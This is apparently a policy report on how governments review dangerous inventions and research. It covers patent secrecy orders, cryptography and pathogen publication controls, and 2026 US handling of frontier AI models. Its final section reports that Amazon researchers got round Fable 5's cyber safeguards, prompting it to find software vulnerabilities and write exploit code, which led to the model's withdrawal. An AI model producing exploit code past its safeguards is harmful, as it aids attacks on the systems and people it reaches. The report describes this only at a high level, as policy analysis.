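Time pressure leads to more patents partly because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it must grant it. A licensing agency that has to prove danger before refusing would probably also approve applications it should refuse when its staff were overworked. An agency that requires the applicant to prove safety, as ControlAI proposes, would be more likely to refuse harmless applications or leave them undecided. Giving reviewers enough time would reduce both kinds of error.

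An agency should also avoid rewarding officials for opening cases, as the USPTO's production credits do. Otherwise, developers could submit a simple version of a model first and make large changes after the initial review, when officials had little time left to examine them. Credit for later work should depend on how much the model has changed. The agency should calculate its error rates only from decisions someone has checked, and choose which decisions to check at random.

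Patent examiners told GAO that the classification system often sends applications to people without the right expertise, and that reassigning a case is so slow that many examiners just review it themselves. Some had never studied gene editing or the AI methods that now appear in biology applications. This problem would be worse in a field as fast-moving as AI.

Judging danger is harder than judging whether an invention is new. A patent examiner compares an invention with existing documents, and another office can check the answer by searching the same documents. An official who licenses a pathogen experiment or an AI model has to predict what strangers will do with it. Extra time helps an examiner because the relevant document often exists. It may help a licensing official less when the evidence doesn't exist yet, unless the official can use the time to run new tests.

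Researchers could measure examiners' mistakes only because they had thousands of similar decisions and an outside check, such as a European ruling on the same invention. BIS decides enough applications that a similar study would be possible if it assigned routine cases at random. An agency for frontier AI models might decide only a few dozen a year, so it could instead give some applications to two teams working separately and compare their answers before deciding. Frequent disagreement would show that the outcome depended on which team reviewed the application.

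## Patent secrecy orders: studies of withheld inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the USPTO screens every patent application for risks to national security, separately from deciding whether the invention is new. It can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention for as long as the government considers disclosure harmful. Such a secrecy order resembles the refusal of a release license, except that the system covers only inventors who apply for a patent.

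### A two-minute screen

Only 26 of nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening, according to NWSEO and POPA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The two unions sued the government after it ended their members' bargaining rights on national-security grounds. In a later motion, the count was 25 screeners, who spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). At that speed, eight or nine people working full time could screen the roughly 475,000 new applications that Squires reported for fiscal 2025.

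The unions had a reason to give low figures, because they wanted to show that security was a minor part of examiners' work. A judge put the case on hold in December 2025, before ruling on the motion (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump*). But the government's main argument did not depend on a large screening staff. The acting commissioner for patents defended the national-security label by citing patents' contribution to the US economy (Robertson 2025, *US patent head defends examiner 'national security' designation*).

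Screeners work from export-control lists and a list of sensitive subjects that the defense agencies supply, according to a 1991 USPTO paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group. The 1971 edition of the defense agencies' list included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. It was still current in 1991, with only a few pages of revisions. Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the government has since released a 2009 edition with nearly everything blacked out. Inventors therefore can't check in advance whether their work is on the list.

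The screeners refer suspect applications to other agencies, which judge the danger. Within the Defense Department, one office sends each application to the armed services and returns their combined recommendation, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. The Department of Energy also reviews applications. If any of these agencies recommends secrecy, the commissioner for patents must issue the order. The USPTO must wait at least six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later, before publishing an application under review, according to the rule reproduced in BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 120*.

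### Orders, compensation and filing abroad

The mildest orders only prevent exports and let the inventor share the invention for ordinary business at home. The strictest treat it as classified information. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

An order lasts one year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can ask the USPTO to lift it and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks either step is unlikely to succeed because the inventor may not know why officials chose the invention for secrecy.

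Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order. A 1980 House committee report found that this right was mostly illusory. Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. If agencies regularly had to pay for the losses they caused, they would have a reason to withhold fewer inventions.

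A secrecy order would achieve little if the inventor could publish the same invention through a foreign patent office. According to Gross (2022), *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, a 1940 law left this possible for inventors who filed abroad first, and Congress began requiring the government's consent for such filings a year later. Today, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to file for a patent abroad, unless six months have passed since the US filing without a secrecy order. The USPTO treats each new US application as a request for this license and usually grants it on the filing receipt. It also holds back international applications that are under a secrecy order, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*. NATO countries impose matching orders on one another's secret applications.

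### How many inventions the government withholds

The USPTO releases yearly figures to the Federation of American Scientists. The table combines the group's report for 2017 with its *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year-end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
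| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The unions' complaint puts new secrecy orders at about 50 a year, which was roughly right for 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024, when there were 356. Even in 2024, only about one new application in 1,300 led to an order. The Navy requested 168 of that year's orders and the Air Force 113, but the figures don't show why the number rose so sharply. For fiscal 2025, the only available total comes from a video, *Your patent sucks*, which gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

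The government imposed an average of only 15 secrecy orders a year on private inventors between 2020 and 2024. Most of the other orders covered inventions by the government or its contractors, so officials usually had some connection to the work before anyone filed for a patent. A licensing agency for AI or biology would deal mainly with private applicants, and the officials who run the secrecy system have much less experience with them.

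In every year in the table, the government lifted fewer than 1% of the secrecy orders in force. This may be because many of the inventions are still sensitive. But officials also have an incentive to renew orders, since they take a risk by lifting one and bear none of the inventor's losses. Outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

The USPTO's figures also omit the number of applications it refers to the defense agencies. The only estimate is old and second-hand. Cliffipedia's *Invention Secrecy Act*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that as of 1997, 5% to 10% of the applications the military reviewed became secret. If that rate still held, the 356 orders in 2024 would have come from about 3,600 to 7,100 referrals, or around 1% of new applications.

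### Secrecy in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the USPTO issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, compared with one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. On November 30, 1945, it lifted all of them except those the reviewing agencies had asked to keep. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year.

Gross used the sudden end of the program to compare similar inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time. Simply comparing secret patents with all others would be misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and a similar one filed in 1945 for only a few months, mainly because of when the war ended. Gross found archival records of 8,475 secret applications, 6,353 of which eventually became patents. For comparison, the records also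 covered 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret.

Companies moved away from the fields in which they had received orders. Gross compared companies that had received at least one order in a field where they already held patents. A company whose wartime applications in that field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than one with hardly any secret applications, after accounting for prewar patenting. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The effect was strongest among small companies. It was also clear among companies without a wartime research contract but not among those with one, perhaps because the government was a customer for contractors' inventions.

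These companies may have kept inventing and just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks some of them did cut back their research, because large companies would be more likely than small ones to switch to trade secrets. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody has a record of the inventions that companies didn't patent.

To find out whether secrecy also kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The effect therefore seems to have been temporary, at least at this company.

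Secrecy also slowed later inventors. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the change among ordinary patents from the same years and fields. Contractors' patents showed no such difference, and contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners. A licensing agency could likewise reduce the harm from its refusals by giving approved researchers access.

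The secrecy itself seems to have worked. Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in wartime patent titles and tracked their use in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents did not become more common until 1945, when the government lifted the orders. But the government was also classifying military research at the time, so the patent orders may not fully explain the delay. Published books also would not show what foreign spies had learned, such as the atomic-bomb secrets that Soviet agents obtained during the war.

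### Secrecy orders between 1982 and 2000

In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied the peacetime system. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been secret for a time. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked at the earlier patents on which each secret invention had built. Any inventions that the secret one would have inspired would probably have cited those earlier patents too.

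De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared how many further citations older patents received after a new invention built on them, depending on whether that invention was placed under a secrecy order or published as usual. They matched the older patents by technology, filing year, whether the owner was American, and number of citations before the order. For example, they might match two radar patents from 1980 that had each received three citations by 1986, when an invention building on one received a secrecy order and an invention building on the other was published. Their main comparison included only orders that lasted at least three years, and used 505 older patents linked to secret inventions and 1,244 linked to published ones.

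Patents under secrecy orders received an average of 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison group while the orders were in force. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41% reduction relative to the average for both groups. The reduction is about 36% relative to the comparison group alone, and 29% using a statistical method designed for counts. The gap did not close in the five years after the government lifted the orders. The researchers also found fewer later patents with similar wording, so the result doesn't depend only on citations.

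De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant effect for orders that lasted less than a year, as expected if secrecy was the cause. In those years the USPTO did not publish applications before granting a patent, which typically took 23 months, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. Citations from companies that did no research for the Defense Department also fell, which makes it less likely that the decline only reflected military contractors hiding their own follow-up work.

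This is still weaker evidence than the near-random assignment of patent examiners provides. Officials chose which inventions to withhold, and matching can't account for everything they knew. The study also covers only orders that the government later lifted, which lasted about four years on average. Thousands of inventions remain secret, and those may be more dangerous or more valuable.

Fewer later inventions would be a loss if secrecy prevented medical scanners, but the government may have wanted to prevent inventions such as enemy missiles. Radar, ammunition and explosives were among the most common fields in the study. Citation counts can't separate useful inventions from harmful ones, so neither study can show whether secrecy did more good than harm.

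### Lessons for a licensing agency

A dual-use agency could copy the USPTO's division of labor. A few screeners clear about 99% of applications in minutes, if the old referral estimate is roughly right, and specialists in other departments study the rest, so the USPTO doesn't need its own experts on every weapon. But two minutes is enough only when the subject makes the danger obvious. A screener can recognize a missile guidance system from its description, but the description of a dangerous new AI model may look much like that of a harmless one. There are no published figures on how many dangerous inventions the screeners miss. A licensing agency could measure its own misses by adding realistic test applications to the queue without telling its staff.

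A licensing agency should be more careful about copying the rules for imposing and lifting secrecy orders. During the war, any one of four reviewing agencies could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the USPTO lifted it. An official at the time noted a tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. The Invention Secrecy Act later made orders expire after a year unless renewed, but the government still renews more than 99% of them. Expiry would be a stronger protection if the agency had to present new evidence to an outside reviewer before renewing an order.

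The secrecy system also misses anyone who publishes before applying for a patent, or never applies. US law lets inventors publish first and apply up to a year later, when a secrecy order is too late to prevent disclosure. Nestor argues that a 2013 change made this easier, particularly for disclosures abroad. When the USPTO asked in 2012 whether it should also withhold economically important inventions, industry groups warned that companies would avoid the patent system or do less research. A release license for AI models would legally cover all developers, whether or not they wanted a patent, but the agency would still have to find those who released a model without permission.

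Outsiders can do little to check whether the government withholds the right inventions. They can't read the current screening list or the secret applications, and few inventors challenge their orders in court. Information is scarce even after orders are lifted. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any inventions released from secrecy in 2018 had since received patents, the USPTO had no record of any. A licensing agency with secret files would need auditors with security clearances to review both its refusals and its approvals, and to publish how often they disagreed with its decisions.

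## Case histories: cryptography and dangerous pathogen research

Most scientists publish in journals without seeking a patent, so secrecy orders don't apply to them. In two fields, governments have tried to review scientists' work before publication. In cryptography, the study of codes, US officials began trying in the late 1970s and gave up most of their controls in 2000. Reviews of dangerous pathogen research have become stricter since 2012, but governments have rewritten the rules so often that reviewers haven't handled many cases under any one version.

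### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) had little competition in American cryptography until university researchers took up the subject in the 1970s. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the conflict that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned an engineering society that papers planned for its symposium might break the arms-export law. The society held the symposium anyway, and faculty advisers presented some of the papers in place of their graduate students, to be sure of their universities' legal support. The government took no action, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research.

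The NSA did have reasons to worry about published research, which could give foreign governments codes that the agency couldn't break, alert them to weaknesses in their existing codes, and help them attack American ones. Some US coding machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and new theory could shorten their useful lives. But American businesses also needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security as well. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out that the NSA has always had two jobs, intercepting other people's communications and protecting those of the United States. It knew more about codes than any other reviewer could, but it was not neutral about whether the public should have better ones.

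The NSA first tried to influence which research the government paid for. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but would not accept unexplained recommendations against funding. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. The NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated its own.

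Also in 1980, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead they proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or do what the NSA asked. George Davida, a computer scientist whose own invention had briefly been under a secrecy order, was the only member to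 dissent. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It saw a security problem in two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein doesn't record how many people did the reviewing or how long they took, but the work can't have needed a large staff, because the field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

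The NSA mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published. The system offered little protection, since an author could decline to send the paper in. It also depended on everyone who held a copy keeping it private. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but an activist who had obtained the manuscript posted it online.

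### Encryption software as a munition

The government had stronger powers over exports. It classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a license from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. The rules covered technical information as well as products. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials applied them even to talks at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be listening.

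Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. Bernstein then added Commerce to his lawsuit and raised the same objections, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. For him, the move changed little except the agency in charge. He still needed a license to post source code (the version of a program that people write and read) on the internet, though he could print the same code in a book without one.

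In August 1997, federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel found that the new rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government power to stop speech before it happens. She then suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed with Patel. They reasoned that source code counts as speech because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, since they could refuse a license whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security or foreign policy. The procedure also lacked safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, an internal appeal only had to finish within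 a "reasonable time", and the applicant could not ask a court to review the result. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that claiming a violation of constitutional rights was about the only way to get an export decision before a judge. The panel ruled narrowly and did not hold that all software is speech, or that the government could never license the export of source code.

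In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court withdrew its first opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing, Commerce announced changes to its rules, and in January 2000 it exempted publicly available source code from licensing, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the remaining controls in 2002, but a judge dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. A developer who wanted to publish an AI model could therefore use Bernstein's argument but could not rely on the withdrawn opinion as precedent.

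### Why the encryption controls gave way

The courts can't be the whole explanation, because the government gave up far more than it had lost. The panel's ruling covered only source code, but the January 2000 rules also let companies sell finished encryption products of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. The White House had announced the plan in mid-September 1999, while the ruling against it still stood, so the lawsuit probably added some pressure and may have affected the timing.

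Businesses put broader pressure on the export controls. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export encryption products only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used about 250 computers to search enough of them to break a test message in three and a half hours. Foreign banks and online shops had good reason to avoid such products. American software companies wanted to sell one strong version everywhere, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

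Customers could also buy strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. This count somewhat exaggerates the competition, since many of the products were obscure and people abroad mostly used American browsers and operating systems. The controls probably kept much foreign traffic easy to read for several years, as the NSA wanted.

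The internet made the controls on free software nearly useless. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared online in 1991 and soon spread abroad. In 1997 its developers printed the source code of a new version as books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Commercial pressure and foreign supply were probably the main causes of the retreat. The internet had already made the controls on free programs ineffective, but officials could have kept restricting American companies' products for longer if those companies had not been losing customers. The Bernstein case mattered most for researchers, who had no sales to lose and little influence in Congress.

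### A Dutch export license for a scientific paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. He announced the result at a meeting in Malta in September 2011. A US advisory board, which had no power to enforce its recommendations, first advised him and the journal *Science* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It reversed that advice in March 2012 after seeing a revised version of the paper.

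The Dutch government had no procedure for reviewing scientific papers, and the debate in the United States took it by surprise. Officials saw an export license as their only option, according to slides from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021). European export rules restrict know-how about certain viruses but exempt basic research. The government argued that Fouchier's paper went beyond basic research and that sending it to an American journal would be an export. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a license. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the maximum penalty he could have faced at six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He eventually applied under protest.

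CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, approved the license in late April 2012. *Science* published the full paper in June. By the time Bleker decided, the virus had existed for months and many scientists already knew roughly what Fouchier had done. Refusing the license could have kept the exact mutations unpublished, but it could not have removed the risk of a laboratory accident.

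Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, so similar H5N1 papers would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that decision. It ruled that the lower court should not have taken up the case, because Fouchier had already received a license. The annulment left open where basic research ends. As in the Bernstein case, the government had let the researcher publish before the courts settled whether it could stop him.

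### US funding reviews from 2017

The US government had more influence at an earlier stage, because it pays for much of the world's pathogen research, including Fouchier's. In October 2014 it paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a special review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) or any other funding agency within HHS was supposed to refer a proposal to a committee of officials from across the department if it could reasonably anticipate that the project would create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The committee advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the work.

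By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or perhaps NIH referred too few projects. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since GAO found in 2023 that HHS had not given agencies a clear standard for what they could "reasonably anticipate".

NIH also never referred a project on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research group, and a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH staff had concluded that the work did not qualify. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original, a result NIH later called unexpected. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. But the episode exposed a weakness in the review, because the committee could examine only what NIH sent it, and NIH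 relied on predictions about experiments that scientists were running because they didn't know the outcome.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House merged the 2017 review with older rules on dual-use biology, as NIH explained to its grantees. The new policy would have sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than a 2023 proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the wider list of pathogens and experiments added substantial burdens for researchers and university reviewers.

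The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research on May 7, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it told researchers how it would end or suspend existing projects. The replacement policy was more than ten months late.

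The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) permanently bans federal funding for work that aims to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. It lists seven outcomes of concern, such as easier spread, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct organism. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed the ban and interpreted it as covering experiments like Fouchier's.

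Research that only might have one of these outcomes goes to a single review board for the whole government. The board has 90 days to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in urgent cases. The funding agency still makes the decision. The board's members are to include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The policy doesn't set the number of members or provide any staff or money.

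The lead researcher still makes the first judgment and must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks before the board sees the case. A deliberately false answer can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, so an audit has at most a one-in-four chance of catching a false one. If researchers gave 10,000 "no" answers a year (an invented figure), auditing a quarter of them would add 2,500 cases to the board's work, far more than the three projects the HHS committee reviewed.

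The hardest cases will be those on the border between the two categories, because one category is banned and the other is reviewed. Under the policy, research has "potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy never defines a "substantial risk". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favors stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

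The policy is only a condition of federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report any privately funded work of this kind, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. Banning the research everywhere would require a new law. Purely computational work, such as designing a pathogen with software, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns.

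The agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the board and until November 17 to issue guidance for research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until its own requirements were ready. NIH does not appear to have published those requirements by early December. If so, some researchers had waited about a year and a half for a review that had not begun. The 90-day limit did not help them, because it starts only when the board receives their papers.

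### The Risky Research Review Act

A board created by statute would be harder for a new president to replace. In March 2025, Republican Senator Rand Paul and Democratic Senator Gary Peters introduced the Risky Research Review Act (U.S. Congress, *S. 854*, 2025), which would set up an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its nine members would be an executive director, five life scientists, two national-security experts and a biosafety expert. According to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), the board could allow, pause or require changes to federally funded research on especially dangerous pathogens, and agencies would have to obey its decisions.

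This would remove one weakness of the 2017 system, in which NIH could both favor a project and decide what to do with the committee's advice. It would not cover research without federal funding, and the board would still need a reliable way to find risky proposals that scientists or agencies had failed to flag. A binding veto may also make the board more cautious than an advisory committee, since its members would take the blame for any disaster that followed an approval.

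According to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate committee advanced the bill on July 30, 2025, and formally sent it to the full Senate that September. At the last recorded step, it was still on the Senate's calendar. AIP lists no action on the House version after its introduction. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A 2024 version cleared committee but expired with the previous Congress.

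The Congressional Budget Office does not appear to have published a cost estimate for this bill. Senate committees normally include the estimate in a written report, but The Lobby News' *Risky Research Review Act* notes that the committee sent the bill forward without a report. The cost would depend heavily on how many proposals the board had to read, and experience since 2017 is a poor guide. Three projects in five years would hardly occupy one employee, but thorough audits of ordinary proposals could occupy dozens.

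### What case histories can and cannot show

These histories show how a review can fail. An author doesn't submit a paper, a funding agency doesn't refer a project, or a copy gets out while officials are still deciding. Each has happened at least once, so anyone designing a licensing agency has to plan for all three. The NSA's review also shows that a purely voluntary system can work for a time when there are few researchers and the reviewers know the subject.

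These case histories can't show how often reviews succeed or fail. Even if one in 20 of the papers the NSA cleared were dangerous, a run of 44 harmless ones would still happen about one time in ten. A clean record would therefore prove little, and nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the record was clean. Three pathogen projects are too few for even this sort of estimate. The famous cases are also unusual. Fouchier's paper attracted attention because scientists fought over it in public, while projects that researchers quietly dropped to avoid a review don't appear among the known cases.

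### Scope, foreign supply and advance warning

| Review | Scope | Supply from elsewhere | Could officials recognize the danger in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | About 46 papers in the first years, all voluntary | Growing as more researchers entered the field | Often, because the NSA used such methods itself |
| Encryption exports, until 2000 | Nearly all strong encryption leaving the country | Hundreds of foreign products | They could measure strength, but not foresee the user |
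| Dutch license, 2012 | One paper | A second laboratory had a similar result | Yes, but only after the experiment |
| HHS funding review, from 2017 | Three projects by early 2023 | Private and foreign laboratories | Only by predicting the result |

The Dutch license covered only one paper, yet scientists criticized the requirement as censorship and a threat to academic freedom, according to UNODA. The NSA's review of cryptography papers went more smoothly, probably in part because it was voluntary. Wallerstein also credits the field's small size, the agency's expertise and the rarity of problem papers, and warns that other sciences lack these advantages. Export controls on encryption had a much wider scope. Once every bank and online shop needed the technology, the controls burdened far more harmless users than dangerous ones.

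Foreign supply weakened both kinds of control, but it weakened encryption controls more. Encryption software works as soon as someone installs it, so one foreign seller or leaked copy was enough to defeat the controls. A description of a dangerous virus is less useful without a laboratory, materials and skill, and withholding the details can still slow someone down. Even so, the Dutch minister could not have kept the general method secret by refusing Fouchier's license, because a team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had independently made a related flu virus that spread between ferrets. *Nature* published that team's paper in May 2012, a month before Fouchier's appeared.

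Officials could easily recognize strong encryption, since anyone can check the length of a key. But long keys protect hospitals as well as spies, so key length did not identify dangerous exports. In pathogen research, the worrying outcomes have long been clear. Wain-Hobson points out that most of the seven on the 2026 list had already appeared in a 2004 report. Officials have had more trouble predicting which experiments will produce these outcomes. A funding review can prevent the work, but it happens before anyone knows the result. By the time of a publication review, the result is known but the virus already exists.

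## Case histories: approval of AI models in the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments now decide when the public may use some AI models. The US government began doing so in June 2026, without a licensing law, and its decisions that summer covered models from two developers. China has required developers to file public generative AI services with its internet regulator since August 2023, and has cleared hundreds of them.

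### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the models that scored high enough. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

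A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. These partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The order doesn't limit how long they may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

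Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models, so officials can't cite the framework as a legal basis for licensing. But the clause does not limit their powers under other laws, including export control. The order also gives developers no rights enforceable in court.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the same section sets up a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Kristian Stout, a scholar at a research center that opposes licensing, liked the voluntary design but warned that a review based on classified tests could "grow teeth later", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). The government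 took a developer's models off the market ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations working on cyber defense could use it. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected.

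On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Its researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, without describing the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users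 had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The administration had a reasonable argument for acting. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay can help even if attackers eventually get the same abilities, because defenders can repair their systems in the meantime. Another official, quoted by Politico and then by IAPP, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern that an organization in China might have gained access to Mythos.

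Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its refusal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no frontier developer could release anything. Days later, sources on the two sides still disagreed about whether the company had offered to fix the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

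The company's statement supported a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

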